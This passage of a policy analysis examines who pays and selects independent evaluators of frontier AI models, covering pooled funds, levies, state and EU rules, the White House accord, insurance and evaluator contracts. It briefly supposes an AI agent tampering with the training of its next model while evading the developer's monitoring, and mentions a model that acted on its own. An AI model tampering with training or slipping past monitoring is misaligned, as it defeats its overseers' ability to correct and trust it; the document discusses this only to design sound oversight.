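Kalkar and colleagues also want to withhold the findings from the administrator, in case knowing them affects its impartiality. This is sensible but hard to combine with the conditions for payment, because somebody has to judge whether an evaluator had a good reason for departing from its plan, and the reason will often be something the evaluator found. The oversight body, which receives the full findings, could make that judgement and tell the administrator only whether to pay.

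### What existing funds do

Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several existing arrangements. Most weren't designed for hiring examiners, so each is a precedent for only part of their plan.

| Fund | Who pays | Must they pay? | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | US listed companies and securities dealers | Yes | Oversight of auditors |
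| US drug review fees | Drug companies | Yes | Government review of drug trials |
| Oversight Board trust | Meta | No | Rulings on Meta's content decisions |
| International Accord | Clothing brands | Only if they sign | Factory safety programmes |
| Health Effects Institute | Car makers and the US government | No | Research on air pollution |

The PCAOB, created after the Enron scandal, is the closest model for collecting money. Companies that fail to pay its fee can face legal action, and the SEC oversees its budget. But the fee funds the PCAOB's checks on auditors, and each company still chooses its own auditor and pays it separately. The PCAOB is therefore evidence that a levy can work, but it offers little evidence about how to assign evaluators to companies.

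Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, but they don't choose who reviews a drug, because the agency's own staff do it. The companies run the clinical trials that the staff review, so an AI equivalent would look more like METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports than like a fresh test of a model. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, which gives the companies a regular chance to argue over what they get for their money.

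Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta set up an irrevocable trust to pay for it, with initial funding that Kalkar and colleagues put at $130 million over six years. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' consent. Meta can't take back money that is already in the trust, so a member who rules against the company doesn't risk losing this year's salary. But the board couldn't continue for long without further payments from Meta.

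The International Accord, which covers safety in textile and clothing factories, shows how companies of different sizes can share costs. Only brands that sign pay, on a sliding scale that also depends on how many have signed.

The Health Effects Institute protects its research from its sponsors by having one committee oversee the research and another review it. Both committees work independently of the government and the car makers that fund the institute. An AI fund could copy this by having different people assign an evaluation and judge its quality.

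AI already has a looser kind of pooled fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which combines money from developers and philanthropists to give grants for safety research. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it independently at first, an arrangement that Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent. The Forum, which is made up of developers, has since taken over the management, so those developers are now closer to the grants. The fund may still choose good projects, but it is a weaker model for hiring people to examine those same developers.

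None of these funds does all three of requiring companies to pay, choosing a private examiner for each company, and paying that examiner. Brundage and colleagues found only limited evidence on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and declined to recommend one.

### Dividing a levy of $125 million

Four hypothetical developers might spend $100 billion, $80 billion, $50 billion and $20 billion a year on equipment for general-purpose AI, amounts within Koivula and Tlaie's range from 2025. At a rate of 0.05%, they would contribute $50 million, $40 million, $25 million and $10 million, or $125 million in all. The largest companies have increased their spending since 2025. If all four developers had doubled theirs, the same rate would raise $250 million.

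The administrator might divide the $125 million among Kalkar and colleagues' five accounts like this. The percentages are invented.

| Account | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 60% | $75 million |
| Protected reserve | 15% | $18.75 million |
| Shared methods and new evaluators | 10% | $12.5 million |
| Public reporting | 5% | $6.25 million |
| Administration and oversight | 10% | $12.5 million |

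Leading developers release a model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Four developers at that pace would release 24 models a year, so the fund could spend about $3.1 million on each model, enough for three evaluations at $1 million apiece.

Finding the evaluators would be harder. At $200,000 per expert, $75 million would pay for 375 people. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, counting government institutes and specialist non-profits. The levy could therefore pay for roughly as many evaluators as the field already has, and for the first few years much of the money might be better spent on training new ones.

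Now suppose that the second-largest developer, Beta, plans to release a model in ten weeks. The administrator asks for proposals to test whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen, and three evaluators bid. The committee rejects the $700,000 bid before looking at prices, because that evaluator has nowhere secure to run a model without its safeguards. The other two are good enough, so the committee picks the cheaper one, at $1 million rather than $1.4 million.

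Beta objects that the winning evaluator's lead scientist owns shares in a rival developer and that the evaluator's last report on Beta was harsh. The committee accepts the first objection, and the evaluator puts someone else in charge. The committee dismisses the second because a harsh report is neither a conflict of interest nor a gap in qualifications.

The evaluator gets $300,000 after collecting its data, $400,000 after delivering its evidence and $300,000 for the final report. It earns the same $1 million whether it finds the model harmless or dangerous. If the result looks doubtful, the administrator can use the reserve to pay another team to repeat the work.

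| Beta no longer decides | Beta still decides |
|---|---|
| Who does this evaluation | Whether to hire other evaluators as well |
| Which methods the evaluator uses and what it charges | When to finish the model and hand it over |
| Whether the evaluator gets paid after a bad report | How to respond to the findings, unless a law requires something |
| Whether the evaluator gets more work from the fund | Whether to offer the evaluator's staff jobs or free credits |

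Some decisions in the right-hand column could undo those on the left. For example, Beta could pay for a second, more favorable evaluation and put both in its system card, much as a bank could have shopped for another credit rating after the one assigned to it. Requiring the assigned evaluation to come first in the card would help readers a little.

Late delivery is a more practical problem. If Beta hands over the model a week before release, it shortens the test without breaking any rule about money. Payment in stages could make this worse, because an evaluator that can't collect its data doesn't earn the first payment. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. The fund should treat such a report as finished work and pay for it in full.

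### Finding the right evaluator in time

A developer that chooses its own evaluator may choose a lenient one, but it may also know who is best at the job. A company worried about its model's hacking skills can go directly to a specialist such as Irregular. A committee choosing for the company could send good general testers who miss what a specialist would have seen.

Kalkar and colleagues would reduce this risk by licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work and making them compete on their plans. If no single evaluator has all the skills, several could bid together, with one of them responsible for the result. Developers could also give technical advice on the request for proposals. They know the model, so their advice would often be valuable, but a developer could use it to suggest requirements that only its favourite evaluator meets. Publishing the advice would make this easier to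 spot.

Delay is a more serious problem. If evaluators have two weeks to bid, the committee takes a week to compare the plans, and the developer has a week to object, half the usual two months between releases passes before anyone starts testing the model. Developers could fairly complain if the fund's paperwork delayed a release. They might also release the model before the evaluator has finished.

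The fund could avoid most of the delay by assigning evaluators to developers rather than to models. One team might handle all of Beta's pathogen tests for two years, with its contract and security checks settled in advance. The committee would then only need to approve the plan for each new model. The team would also learn how Beta's systems work, and a retainer would let the evaluator keep staff available in case a release date moved. But over two years, team members might befriend Beta's staff and start hoping for jobs there, so the fund would need to rotate teams.

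### Companies that leave, and competition law

In the example, the largest developer contributes 40% of the fund. If it left, the fund would fall from $125 million to $75 million. Leaving would save the company only 0.05% of its capital spending, so cost probably wouldn't be the reason. It would be more likely to leave after a report it disliked, or shortly before one it feared. Everyone at the fund would know this, so the administrator might start choosing evaluators acceptable to the largest contributors.

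An irrevocable trust like Meta's would weaken the threat, especially if developers paid several years ahead, but the threat would remain because the administrator would know when the money was due to run out. Customers and insurers could give companies a reason to stay. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers might charge less to developers that submit to credible assessments. They admit AI is hard to insure, because one failure could harm many people in many countries at once, and they think clearer liability laws would have to come first.

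A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving the fund, but a legislature would have to pass it. Until then, a voluntary fund may be the only kind available. It could still be better than having developers pay evaluators directly, provided that any developer that left had to do so publicly and give its reasons.

Voluntary funds may also conflict with competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals about what to pay a supplier or whether to deal with one. Four developers that bought most of the world's frontier evaluations through one fund could hold down evaluators' fees. An evaluator the fund rejected might have few other customers. If the developers met to plan the year's work, each could learn when the others intended to release their models.

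Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit, with input from civil society as well as industry, would help address such concerns. It should help most if developers do little beyond sending money. They would tell the administrator their release dates in confidence and have no say in fees or in which evaluators qualify. A levy set by law is probably safer still, since the companies would not need to agree on anything among themselves.

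### Who influences the committee

Developers could influence the allocation committee without holding seats on it. The people who understand frontier models well enough to compare evaluation plans have often worked for a developer, and some will own shares in one. Disclosure and recusal can deal with the shares, but the field is so small that recusals might sometimes leave too few members to vote.

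Shared beliefs are harder to deal with. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of its members have close ties to the industry and to charities linked with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight and has worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy.

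It's unsurprising that the same names recur in such a young field, and these links don't show that anyone's findings are wrong. They would matter more under a single fund, because a committee drawn from this circle could pay for tests of deception and virology every year and never pay for research on, say, how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. At present, researchers with different concerns can look for another donor.

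Kalkar and colleagues share the concern, and would have lawmakers rather than evaluators decide which risks call for an independent evaluation. They also admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and ask for more research on them. They themselves think evaluation concentrates too much on catastrophes and frontier companies, so a committee of people like them would have different blind spots. Two of them organise FRAME, a project that tests how AI works in everyday use, which is the kind of evaluation they want more of.

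Every committee will have opinions, so the best protection is probably to fund evaluators with different views. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on each frontier developer to host several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and let them publicise how their conclusions differ. A fund could do something similar with its reserve. In the example, the $75 million account pays for 75 evaluations at $1 million each. Also assigning one in five to a second team with a different outlook would cost $15 million. The $18.75 million reserve could cover this, but only $3.75 million would remain for incidents.

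### Depending on the fund instead

An evaluator that gets most of its income from a fund will want to please the committee that runs it, just as one that depends on grants wants to please its donors. The committee might prefer mild reports if it feared a quarrel with developers, or alarming ones if it wanted to justify its budget.

Keeping findings away from the administrator would help, as would the ban on bonuses. But the committee would also look at quality reviews of an evaluator's past work. The reviewers would have read the findings, and one who disliked a conclusion could call the method weak. Putting the administrator inside the oversight body would add another risk, even with separate governors, because an evaluator that fell out with that body could lose both its licence and its main customer. Housing the two separately would cost more but make the evaluator's position much safer.

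Other sources of income would also protect evaluators. METR could risk offending a fund because it has donations, which already let it refuse developers' money. But donors can have their own interests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A pool that accepted philanthropic money could have the same problem, so it should publish its donors' relevant investments.

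Bak-Coleman also points out that the Forum's standard can't stop evaluators' hope of future access from affecting their evaluations. A fund has the same weakness unless developers must admit whichever evaluator the committee sends. If Beta can turn away an evaluator by finding fault with its security, the evaluator still has to stay on good terms with Beta, even though the fund pays it.

### Support from Anthropic and Miles Brundage

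When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly, it also said that it supports pooled or public funding in principle, Stanciuc reported. Companies rarely criticise their own arrangements when announcing them, and the admission will make it harder for Anthropic to defend direct payment once an alternative exists.

Anthropic expects to invest $200 million or more a year under that agreement. That is at least four times what a 0.05% levy under Koivula and Tlaie's plan would have taken from the biggest spender in 2025, and more than the total of $125 million in the example. Not all of Anthropic's investment will be fees, but a company that can commit so much to one arrangement could easily afford its share of a pool.

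Anthropic also doesn't need to wait for its competitors, since Meta set up its trust alone. Anthropic could put several years' money into a similar trust and let independent trustees choose the evaluators, possibly including Accenture. Other developers could join later. With only one contributor, the trust wouldn't be a pool and its trustees would worry about the next payment, but Anthropic would at least no longer choose its own evaluators.

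Brundage, who runs AVERI, has raised pooled industry funding as a way to pay for large-scale auditing. According to MINT Research, though, he is most confident that any explicit policy on payment would be better than drifting towards weak standards and money from the audited companies, as he thinks financial auditing did. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers, so a pool might let it benefit from the industry's money without depending on one company.

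In their January paper, Brundage and colleagues wrote that payment by insurers or regulators deserved particular attention. An insurer that covers a developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has reason to want an accurate report. They also suggested that business customers in high-stakes sectors could pay, and that even a small levy on the industry could in some cases fund a large expansion of auditing.

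## Laws and licences that require outside assessment

A law can make outside assessment compulsory, whereas a developer can leave a voluntary fund or turn away an evaluator that a government institute recommends. Illinois enacted the first American state law of this kind in July 2026, and from 2028 the largest developers will need an independent audit every year or face a fine. But Illinois lets each developer hire its own auditor, as do nearly all the other laws, bills and pledges on outside assessment.

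### What a legal duty changes

When a law requires audits, the definition of an acceptable auditor matters almost as much as the duty to have one, because audits will tend to be about as thorough as the least demanding auditor the law allows. Suppose a developer can choose from six qualified evaluators, and all six want to see its records of security incidents before they sign a report. Without a law, the developer can refuse them all. If the law requires an annual audit, the developer has to accept one evaluator's terms, which gives the six more bargaining power. But if one of them will sign without seeing the records, the developer can hire that one.

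A legal duty to be audited also makes each client more valuable to an evaluator. In the earlier example, the evaluator gained $2 million by being lenient and faced an expected penalty of $0.5 million. If compulsory yearly audits doubled the value of its future work, the gain would rise to $4 million and the penalty would stay the same. A law that requires audits can therefore make leniency more tempting, unless it also changes who chooses the auditor or makes a lenient report riskier.

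### Private verifiers with a public licence

Many American proposals would give the work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The Institute for Law and AI criticises this model in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, but gives a fair account of its origins. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned the idea into a model law for legislatures to adapt.

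Under this approach, the government sets the outcome and private verifiers work out how to check it. A state might decide that no AI model should give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. One verifier might require trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. Another might ask virologists to grade the model's answers and inspect the developer's monitoring of suspicious users. Both would submit their methods to the state for a licence, and the developer would hire one of them. If certified models went on to help novices make pathogens, the state could withdraw the verifier's licence.

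Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. The second point is hard to dispute, since leading developers release a model about every two months and a legislature can take years to amend a law. A private verifier could change its tests within days and could probably pay specialists more than a state agency can.

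The benefits of competition are less certain. Verifiers competing for developers' business have good reason to work faster and cut pointless paperwork, but they can also attract clients by asking for less evidence. A government can prevent this only if it can tell an efficient verifier from a lax one. To do that, it needs some of the expertise it was relying on private verifiers to supply.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a verifier's finding would apply to one version of a system, for stated uses in a stated setting, and the verifier would have to review it after an update. This would stop a developer from presenting a favourable finding about one model as proof that the whole company was safe. It would also create a lot of work, since a developer that released six models a year would need at least six findings. To keep the work manageable, lawmakers would decide which uses were risky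 enough to need a verifier. A model might need one when used to screen job applicants but not when used to draft emails.

### Who must be assessed, and who hires the assessor

The main American schemes and the European Union's code differ in whom they cover and what must be disclosed, but all give the developer a large say in choosing its assessor.

| Rule | Who must be assessed | Who selects and pays | What independence means | Who sees the result |
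|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | No financial interest in the developer | The state, and the public in redacted form |
| Connecticut's pilot | Companies that want certification | Typically the developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Left to state approval | Courts, if the company relies on its certification |
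| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The company, if it wants an audit | No operational or management dependence, and no fee tied to the result | The audited company |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (a bill) | Large frontier developers, every six months | Typically the developer, from licensed verifiers | Left mainly to federal licensing | Federal overseers |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign the safety chapter | The developer selects; payment is left open | Evaluators must be external and independent | The EU's AI Office |
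| White House accord | Six companies that signed | The company | The auditor must be "independent" | A committee of the company's board |

### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It goes further than the California and New York laws by adding a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The central duty, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", so the developer hires its own auditor.

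The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its framework. This is narrower than checking whether its models are safe, and the developer writes much of the standard itself. A company that promised to have outside virologists test every model but missed one could fail its audit, while a company that promised outside tests "where appropriate" and decided that no tests were appropriate could pass. If auditors read frameworks literally, developers will have an incentive to make vague promises.

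According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law sets requirements for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Evaluators have had to negotiate such terms for themselves. A developer that hires an auditor under this law but withholds the evidence could be breaking it. According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

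Carahsoft also reports that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. This clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it can't rule out an ordinary audit fee if the developer has to hire the auditor. Accenture would be a harder case, because it might argue that its joint business with Anthropic gives it an interest in selling Claude rather than in Anthropic itself. The attorney general or a court may have to decide whether that argument holds.

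Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that the simplest kind of audit would cost less than the maximum first penalty, so refusing an audit to save money would make little sense. But $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue even for a company at the $500 million threshold. A developer with something serious to hide might prefer the fine, although it would have to explain to customers and investors why it had broken the law, and hiring an undemanding auditor would attract much less attention.

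### California's verifiers, whom nobody has to hire

California's SB 813 began as a much closer copy of the private governance model. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The attorney general would originally have designated private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. A company sued over an injury could have used certification as a complete defence. A later version weakened this protection, so that a court would presume the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Lawmakers eventually removed this presumption too.

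Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the state's official record, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. AI Frontiers says instead that the bill failed in this session. The protection from lawsuits did fail. The Senate accepted the final amendments by 37 votes to none, perhaps because the law no longer requires developers to do anything. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in a press release.

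By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs and when they can lose that status. It must consider suspending or removing an IVO for misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak computer security, among other reasons. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but their employers may later hire the IVOs whose standards they help write.

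The law allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. An IVO should not depend on the company for its operations or management, but the law doesn't limit how much of the IVO's income can come from one client. An IVO with a single client could qualify if it convinced the agency that the money didn't affect its judgement.

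Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding or governance. The reports need not include findings about particular companies. The law also makes an audit performed to a state-identified standard relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer could use the audit to show that it had been careful, and the injured person's lawyers could attack the auditor's independence. That may give developers a better reason to choose a credible auditor than earlier versions of the bill, which would have given legal protection for almost any certificate.

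A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 auditors must register before they sell or conduct a covered audit in the state. Covered audits examine the controls and systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of a new model's hacking skills would probably fall outside the rule unless it was part of such an audit. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency will be able to remove auditors from the register or refer them to the attorney general. Registered auditors must give their reports to the company they audit, but the official summary mentions no duty to publish them.

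Before passing AB 1405, lawmakers weakened its rules on auditors working for companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. The law also bans audits by anyone whose financial, business or employment ties would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This might exclude some recent employees, but a fixed waiting period would be easier to enforce.

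### Connecticut, Congress and the European Union

Connecticut is trying the licensing model on a small scale. Its 2026 AI law created a multi-year pilot that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues report that these IVOs will judge AI systems against risk standards set by the state. According to AI Frontiers, certification will help companies in court but won't fully protect them from liability. The state could check whether the IVOs reach similar conclusions by sending the same systems to two of them without telling either about the other. If they often disagreed, a company's choice of IVO would probably matter too much.

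Other states are moving more slowly. Virginia has asked a commission to study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. The IVO would check whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risks and report to federal overseers. A company that released a model every two months would still release about three between assessments. By comparison, Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, and using California's designated verifiers is voluntary. The federal bill seems unlikely to pass. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes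 federal legislation on AI safety and that Congress remains at an impasse.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further in one respect by calling for outsiders to test the model itself. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The developer is responsible for finding the evaluators, and any available reports from them go to the AI Office with the developer's own report on the model.

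The appendix lets a developer go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable comparison model, or if it starts looking early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could prove important because there are so few evaluators. A developer that uses it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office can also appoint its own experts, so a developer that hires a lenient evaluator risks a second examination by people it did not choose.

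### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House obtained promises about outside assessment. President Trump signed the document with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Duball gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

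The two-page accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the companies' promise of "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls are working. The accord adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

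Mascellino's phrase "auditor or evaluator" suggests that a group such as METR could do the work without a formal audit. Whoever does it will report to the board committee. That is better than reporting only to the managers whose controls are being examined, but the committee is still part of the company. None of the reported terms require the company to publish the findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. In December, Stan reports, it set some dates. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could therefore start work before it has a standard to audit against. That could be useful if the auditor were free to criticise the draft standards, but an auditor that helped write them would later have to judge its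 own work. The board committees also aim to meet by the end of January, probably before most auditors have found much to report.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers objects to the IVO schemes because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, much as banks chose their credit rating agencies. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer pays for its mistakes out of its own capital, while a verifier might lose only a client.

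Suppose the law requires a developer to carry insurance for $1 billion of harm to other people. If the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, it expects to pay $10 million a year on average, and charges slightly more than that. If a flaw in the model's safeguards makes the real chance 3%, the expected cost is $30 million and the insurer loses almost $20 million a year on average. The insurer would therefore be willing to spend $1 million on an evaluation that found the flaw, because it could then raise the price or refuse cover until the developer fixed it.

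An evaluator working for this insurer would win repeat business by being accurate. The insurer also loses money when an evaluator makes an honest mistake, so it has reason to check for wishful thinking as well as dishonesty. A developer could still shop around for the most optimistic insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money. Its salespeople might not worry about that risk if they are paid commission this year and expect to change jobs before any claim arrives.

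Insurance works less well for the worst disasters, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. In another invented example, a developer with a $1 billion policy has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and a separate 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion.

| Event | Expected yearly harm | Insurer's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion accident | $10 million | $10 million |
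| $100 billion catastrophe | $100 million | $1 million |

A safeguard that halved the chance of the catastrophe would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $0.5 million. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year, it would be well worth having, but the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

Requiring $100 billion of cover would bring the insurer's interests closer to the public's, but there might be no insurer willing to sell it. Insurers normally rely on many clients whose accidents are unrelated, and on past claims to help set prices. There are only a few frontier developers and no record of catastrophic AI claims. One flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of businesses on the same day, and competitors' models might have the same flaw. A big enough disaster could bankrupt the insurer before it had paid most of the victims.

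American law requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance. If an accident's damages exceed that coverage, all operators must contribute to a shared pool, up to a legal limit. A similar pool for AI would give developers a financial interest in one another's safety, but victims or taxpayers would still bear any losses beyond the limit.

Insurers also care only about harm that a court might make their client pay for. Duball notes that liability for AI is hard to assess without clear rules, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident may show whether a company can avoid responsibility because its model acted on its own. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, a court might blame only the terrorist. The developer's insurer would then have little reason to pay for virology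 tests. Compulsory insurance seems more promising for common harms with clear victims, such as data breaches, than for the catastrophes most of these laws address.

### The threat of losing a licence

Supporters of licensed verifiers can reply that a developer's payments are less likely to bias a verifier if another body can put it out of business, because a verifier that favoured one client would risk its income from all of them. California's agency will have that power over IVOs, as would the oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

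The strength of this threat depends on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose it has *n* clients, each offering future work worth *V*. As before, leniency towards one client is worth (*g* − *b*) × *V*, where *g* and *b* are the chances of renewal after a good report and a bad one. If the regulator discovers it, which happens with probability *p*, the verifier loses its licence and all its clients, worth *n* × *V*. The value of the work cancels out, so leniency pays only if

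*p* < (*g* − *b*) / *n*

If a good report raises the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points, a verifier with 20 clients is better off being honest if the regulator catches more than 2% of lenient reports. With four clients, the regulator must catch more than 10%, and with one client, more than 40%. Licensing therefore gives weaker protection in frontier AI than in accounting, where a large firm may have thousands of clients. Letting verifiers assess businesses that use AI, as well as those that build it, would help by giving them more clients to lose.

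Regulators could also catch more of the lenient reports. If a regulator rechecked one report in five, as the researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and each recheck had an even chance of exposing leniency, it would catch 10% of lenient reports. That would be just enough to deter the verifier with four clients. The regulator would need the original evidence for these rechecks, so the law should require verifiers to keep it and let the regulator see it.

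A regulator may hesitate to use its strongest penalty. If Connecticut approved five IVOs and then removed one, it would lose a fifth of them and cast doubt on every system the removed IVO had certified. The other four would know how badly the state needed them. A smaller penalty would be more believable. For example, the state could suspend an IVO from pathogen work but let it continue to audit computer security.

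A licence also doesn't have to leave the choice of verifier to the developer. In its pilot, Connecticut could follow the example of British financial regulators by letting companies apply for certification but having the department choose an approved IVO for each one.

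## Contract terms on access, conflicts of interest and disputes

An evaluator needs a contract that lets it do its work, even if a law makes the developer accept an evaluator and a broker chooses which one. The contract determines which records the evaluator can open, whom it can interview and what happens when the developer refuses a request.

Evaluators can't easily learn from one another's contracts. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the terms of the agreement were confidential, so an evaluator that negotiated good terms couldn't tell others to ask for the same. A broker could avoid this problem by publishing a standard contract.

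### What to settle before work begins

The contract has to define the scope, meaning the questions the evaluator may study, and explain how the evaluator can widen it. Suppose an evaluator is studying whether a developer would notice if one of its AI agents tampered with the training of its next model. The evaluator might start with the monitoring software and then learn that some teams run agents outside it. If the contract covers only the software, the evaluator must negotiate again or ignore what may be the most important fact.

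The contract also has to settle the depth of access. In 2025 OpenAI supplied models that were ready for the public by default, and gave deeper access when it thought an evaluation needed it. An evaluator that needs a model without its safeguards, or the model's raw reasoning, should therefore get that in writing. The contract should also name the software around the model, called the harness. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has warned that testing a model without its harness can miss what the complete agent does (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

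Computing power needs a figure, because rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator has a 26% chance of seeing it in 300 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. At a hypothetical $20 a run, the smaller test would cost $6,000 and the larger one $60,000. A contract that promises only "reasonable" computing would let the developer decide which of the two the evaluator can run.

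Interviews with the developer's employees can save an evaluator weeks, since an engineer might explain in five minutes why a log has a gap. The contract should establish whom the evaluator can talk to, whether a manager or lawyer sits in, and whether employees can contact the evaluator first. It should also protect employees who say something unwelcome.

The parties need to agree on when the work happens as well as how long it lasts. Charnock and colleagues list four possibilities: whenever the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an event such as a serious incident, or unannounced, at a time the evaluator chooses. Unannounced visits are the hardest to prepare for, which is why the researchers in Gujarat used them to check pollution readings. Evaluators also need notice of new training runs and of any plan to end their access. A two-year contract gives them little more security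 than a two-week one if the developer can cancel it on a day's notice.

### What developers want from assessors

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's member companies decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. They choose what they think is most likely to produce useful evidence, given the model, its intended use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. The report gives three purposes for outside assessments, and each calls for a different contract.

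An assessor may confirm the company's own results, sometimes by repeating its tests. Repeating a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Assessors more often repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. An assessor may instead test the company's safety claims with its own methods, which it must be free to choose. A company may also hire outsiders because it lacks staff or expertise. Their work can be valuable, but the company designs it around its own needs, so the contract will look more like a consultant's.

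The Forum says repeating tests takes time and computing, and may be impossible when it would reveal trade secrets or depend on systems the company can't safely share. It suggests targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators. But the developer's own tests determine how far away the model seems, so a mistake in those tests could also reduce the outside scrutiny that would have caught it. A contract could address this by letting the evaluator choose a few checks itself, whatever the developer's results.

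The Forum and evaluators share some common ground. The Forum wants assessors to have independent judgement, and says that reviews of test methods are most useful early, while the company can still change the tests. Early access would also help evaluators, since many of their complaints are about being brought in just before a release.

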